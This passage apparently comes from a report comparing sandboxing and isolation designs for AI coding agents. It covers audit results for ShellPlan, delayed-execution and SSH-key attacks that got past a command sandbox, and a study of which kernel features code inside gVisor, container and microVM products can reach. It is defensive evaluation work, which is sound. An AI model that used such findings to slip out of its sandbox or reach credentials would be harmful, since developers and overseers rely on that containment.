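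This score can't be compared directly with Commey's, because Li did not count reading files outside the project folder as an attack. But Li and Commey had similar experiences. Two rounds of auditing found 33 flaws in ShellPlan, 14 of them affecting security. In a third round, none of 21 attacks succeeded.

ShellPlan also shows how much the choice of ordinary work can affect the share a design appears to block. It allowed 343 of 456 read-only steps in one set of recorded agent sessions. In another set it allowed none of 108, because that agent began every command by changing folder, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Zero-Trust Agent Cells completed 43 of 46 operations, but its author chose those operations, and another agent's habits might produce a very different figure.

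### The missing virtual machine

None of the configurations used a virtual machine, the strongest form of separation among the other views. A virtual machine without the developer's credentials would have stopped the attacks on the SSH key. If it shared the project folder, it would probably have failed to stop the delayed-execution attacks, as the command sandbox did. If it used a private copy of the project, those attacks would have failed until the developer merged the agent's work. A virtual machine would also have run virtual environments and builds without difficulty, so it might have completed more of the work while doing nearly as well on security.

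Other research doesn't fill this gap. Rashidi's survey of 39 papers, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark. Prasakis thinks even comparing just Seatbelt and microVMs needs its own study, because the answer depends on which attacker one assumes.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) is the closest thing to such a comparison, and it covers products for running AI-written code. It examines three products based on microVMs, one based on ordinary containers, and gVisor, which gives programs a substitute kernel. For each, it counts how many of 14 previously exploited kernel features the code inside could reach. The count was 5 for gVisor, 11 for the container product, and 7, 11 and 12 for the three microVM products. Code that can reach a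 feature can't necessarily exploit it, and code in a microVM has its own kernel between it and the host.

The products also differed in how quickly they adopted security fixes, from no delay to more than 471 days. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to rank the five overall, since users with different concerns would weigh the measurements differently. They did not test a running coding agent, so their results can't show how many of the 74 attacks a virtual machine would have stopped.
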